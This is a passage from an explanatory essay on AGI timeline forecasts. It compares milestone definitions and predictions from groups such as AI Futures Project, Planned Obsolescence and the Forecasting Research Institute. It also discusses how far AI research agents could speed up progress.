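Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts depend mainly on whether progress on long coding tasks continues. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of newer METR data and models. The group considers this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A press claim that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast to 2034 conflicts with this update, unless it refers to a later milestone such as superintelligence.

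AI Futures Project also argues that growth might speed up, because people do not have a separate skill for twenty-year projects. In its example, Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook one stage at a time, programming a website, raising money and hiring staff, and changed plans when something failed. Once an AI system has learned to plan, keep records and recover from mistakes, moving from year-long projects to century-long ones may require fewer new skills than moving from one-second tasks to day-long ones. This is plausible for carrying out a project but less so for judgement, because a founder also has to know which of several sensible plans will look foolish in five years.

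AI developers make bolder forecasts, which depend on models taking over AI research. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research used its own more precise definition and put the probability at about 6 percent, but gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction. Anthropic knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do, and it also benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

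Forecasters have recently made mistakes in both directions. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess for the longest METR horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she expected over 100 hours. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a doubling time of 170 days and predicted that AI would do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in four years, or by 2029. The 8.6 doublings in those four years would take less than three years at four months each. The post also considered very short timelines less likely after GPT-5, but agents then improved within months. Forecasts that change this much after a few months of evidence should have wide margins.

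### How definitions change the date

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters using different milestones.

| Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI company would give up its human software engineers before its AI | Median mid-2028 | AI Futures Project |
| AI does all AI research without people | 10 percent by the end of 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| AI outperforms top human experts | 5 percent by the end of 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
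| AI can sustain itself without people | 2.5 percent by the end of 2026 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Superintelligent AI that learns like a brain | 2031 to 2051, with doubts at both ends | Byrnes |
| AI outperforms leading professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI automates complex knowledge work such as AI research | 50 percent by 2060 | Older survey of researchers, reported by Lawfare |
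| AI automates all human labour | 50 percent in the 2100s | The same survey |

Cotra made all three forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, so the fall from 10 to 2.5 percent reflects different milestones rather than disagreement between people. A self-sustaining AI system would need to run mines, chip factories and power stations, which brings in all the difficulties of robotics. The survey of researchers shows a similar but larger effect, since the same group expected the automation of all human labour at least four decades later than that of complex knowledge work.

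The Forecasting Research Institute's date needs particular care. Because its definition covers every non-physical occupation, a single profession with poor feedback could delay AGI by years. The median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving this century. (For superforecasters, the people with strong forecasting records, it is 2047.) The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Combining the two figures roughly gives

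0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or a 40 percent chance by 2050. The date at which the chance reaches 50 percent would be later. Medians from a panel do not combine exactly in this way, but quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they were.

Forecasts of an automated coder in mid-2028 and AGI in 2050 could both be correct. Software would then have changed completely more than twenty years before AI mastered the last few professions. The plausibility of such a long gap depends largely on how much automated coders could shorten it.

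### Could AI research agents remove the obstacles?

If AI systems could do AI research, they might find the missing methods and build the missing environments themselves. Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model added this possibility, and the median date moved from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten.

There is already some evidence that agents can help, since they have run training experiments, written reward functions for simulated robots and found faults in verifiers. Wiblin reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude now writes 80 percent of the company's code.

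The size of the improvements is less impressive. The BabyLM entry that Qiushi Engine produced, for example, led its best outside rival by less than half a point, which hardly narrows the gap between machines and children. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much faster research goes. If AI made part of the work instant and left the rest unchanged,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the work that becomes instant)

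If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making it instant would only double the pace of research. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do at least 90 percent of the work. This calculation may understate the gain, because researchers can change what they do when coding takes little time, for example by testing ideas they would once have rejected as too much trouble. But as Wiblin notes, coding is a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do.

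In his conversation with Patel, Schulman similarly said that a model that can write far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive, because its weaker judgement and limited ability to check its own work slow the research. In the same conversation, Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at the AI company Baseten, described the usual reply. If an agent became even 0.1 percent better than every human researcher, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their numbers and speed would overcome every other bottleneck. O'Neill thinks a lot depends on how far the current combination of transformers and RL is from the best learner a chip could run. If a much better learner exists, a large number of agents might find it. If not, they would be competing for ever smaller improvements.

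Copies also need computers for their experiments. Measured growth in effective computation is about 10.7 times a year, combining 3.6 times from hardware and spending with about three times from algorithms. If agents doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the algorithmic factor would rise to nine and the total to about 32. Effective computation would then grow by a factor of 30 million, the gap between one-second and one-year feedback, in five years instead of seven. This saving is useful but much less than half, because the agents would not have sped up the supply of chips.

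AI agents should be most useful where they can test ideas quickly. For example, they can try thousands of architectures in small networks, looking for ones that learn from less data or forget less, although an architecture that works in a small network may fail in a large one. They can help less with designing rewards for tasks that have no answer key, because an agent that checks another's judgement may miss the same errors.

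In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives full automation of AI research a 10 percent chance by the end of 2026 and considers it much more likely within three to five years. She thinks it would take surprising progress in research judgement and creativity, where AI systems still seem worse than people. But she writes that, for the first time, she sees no solid trend that rules out its happening soon.
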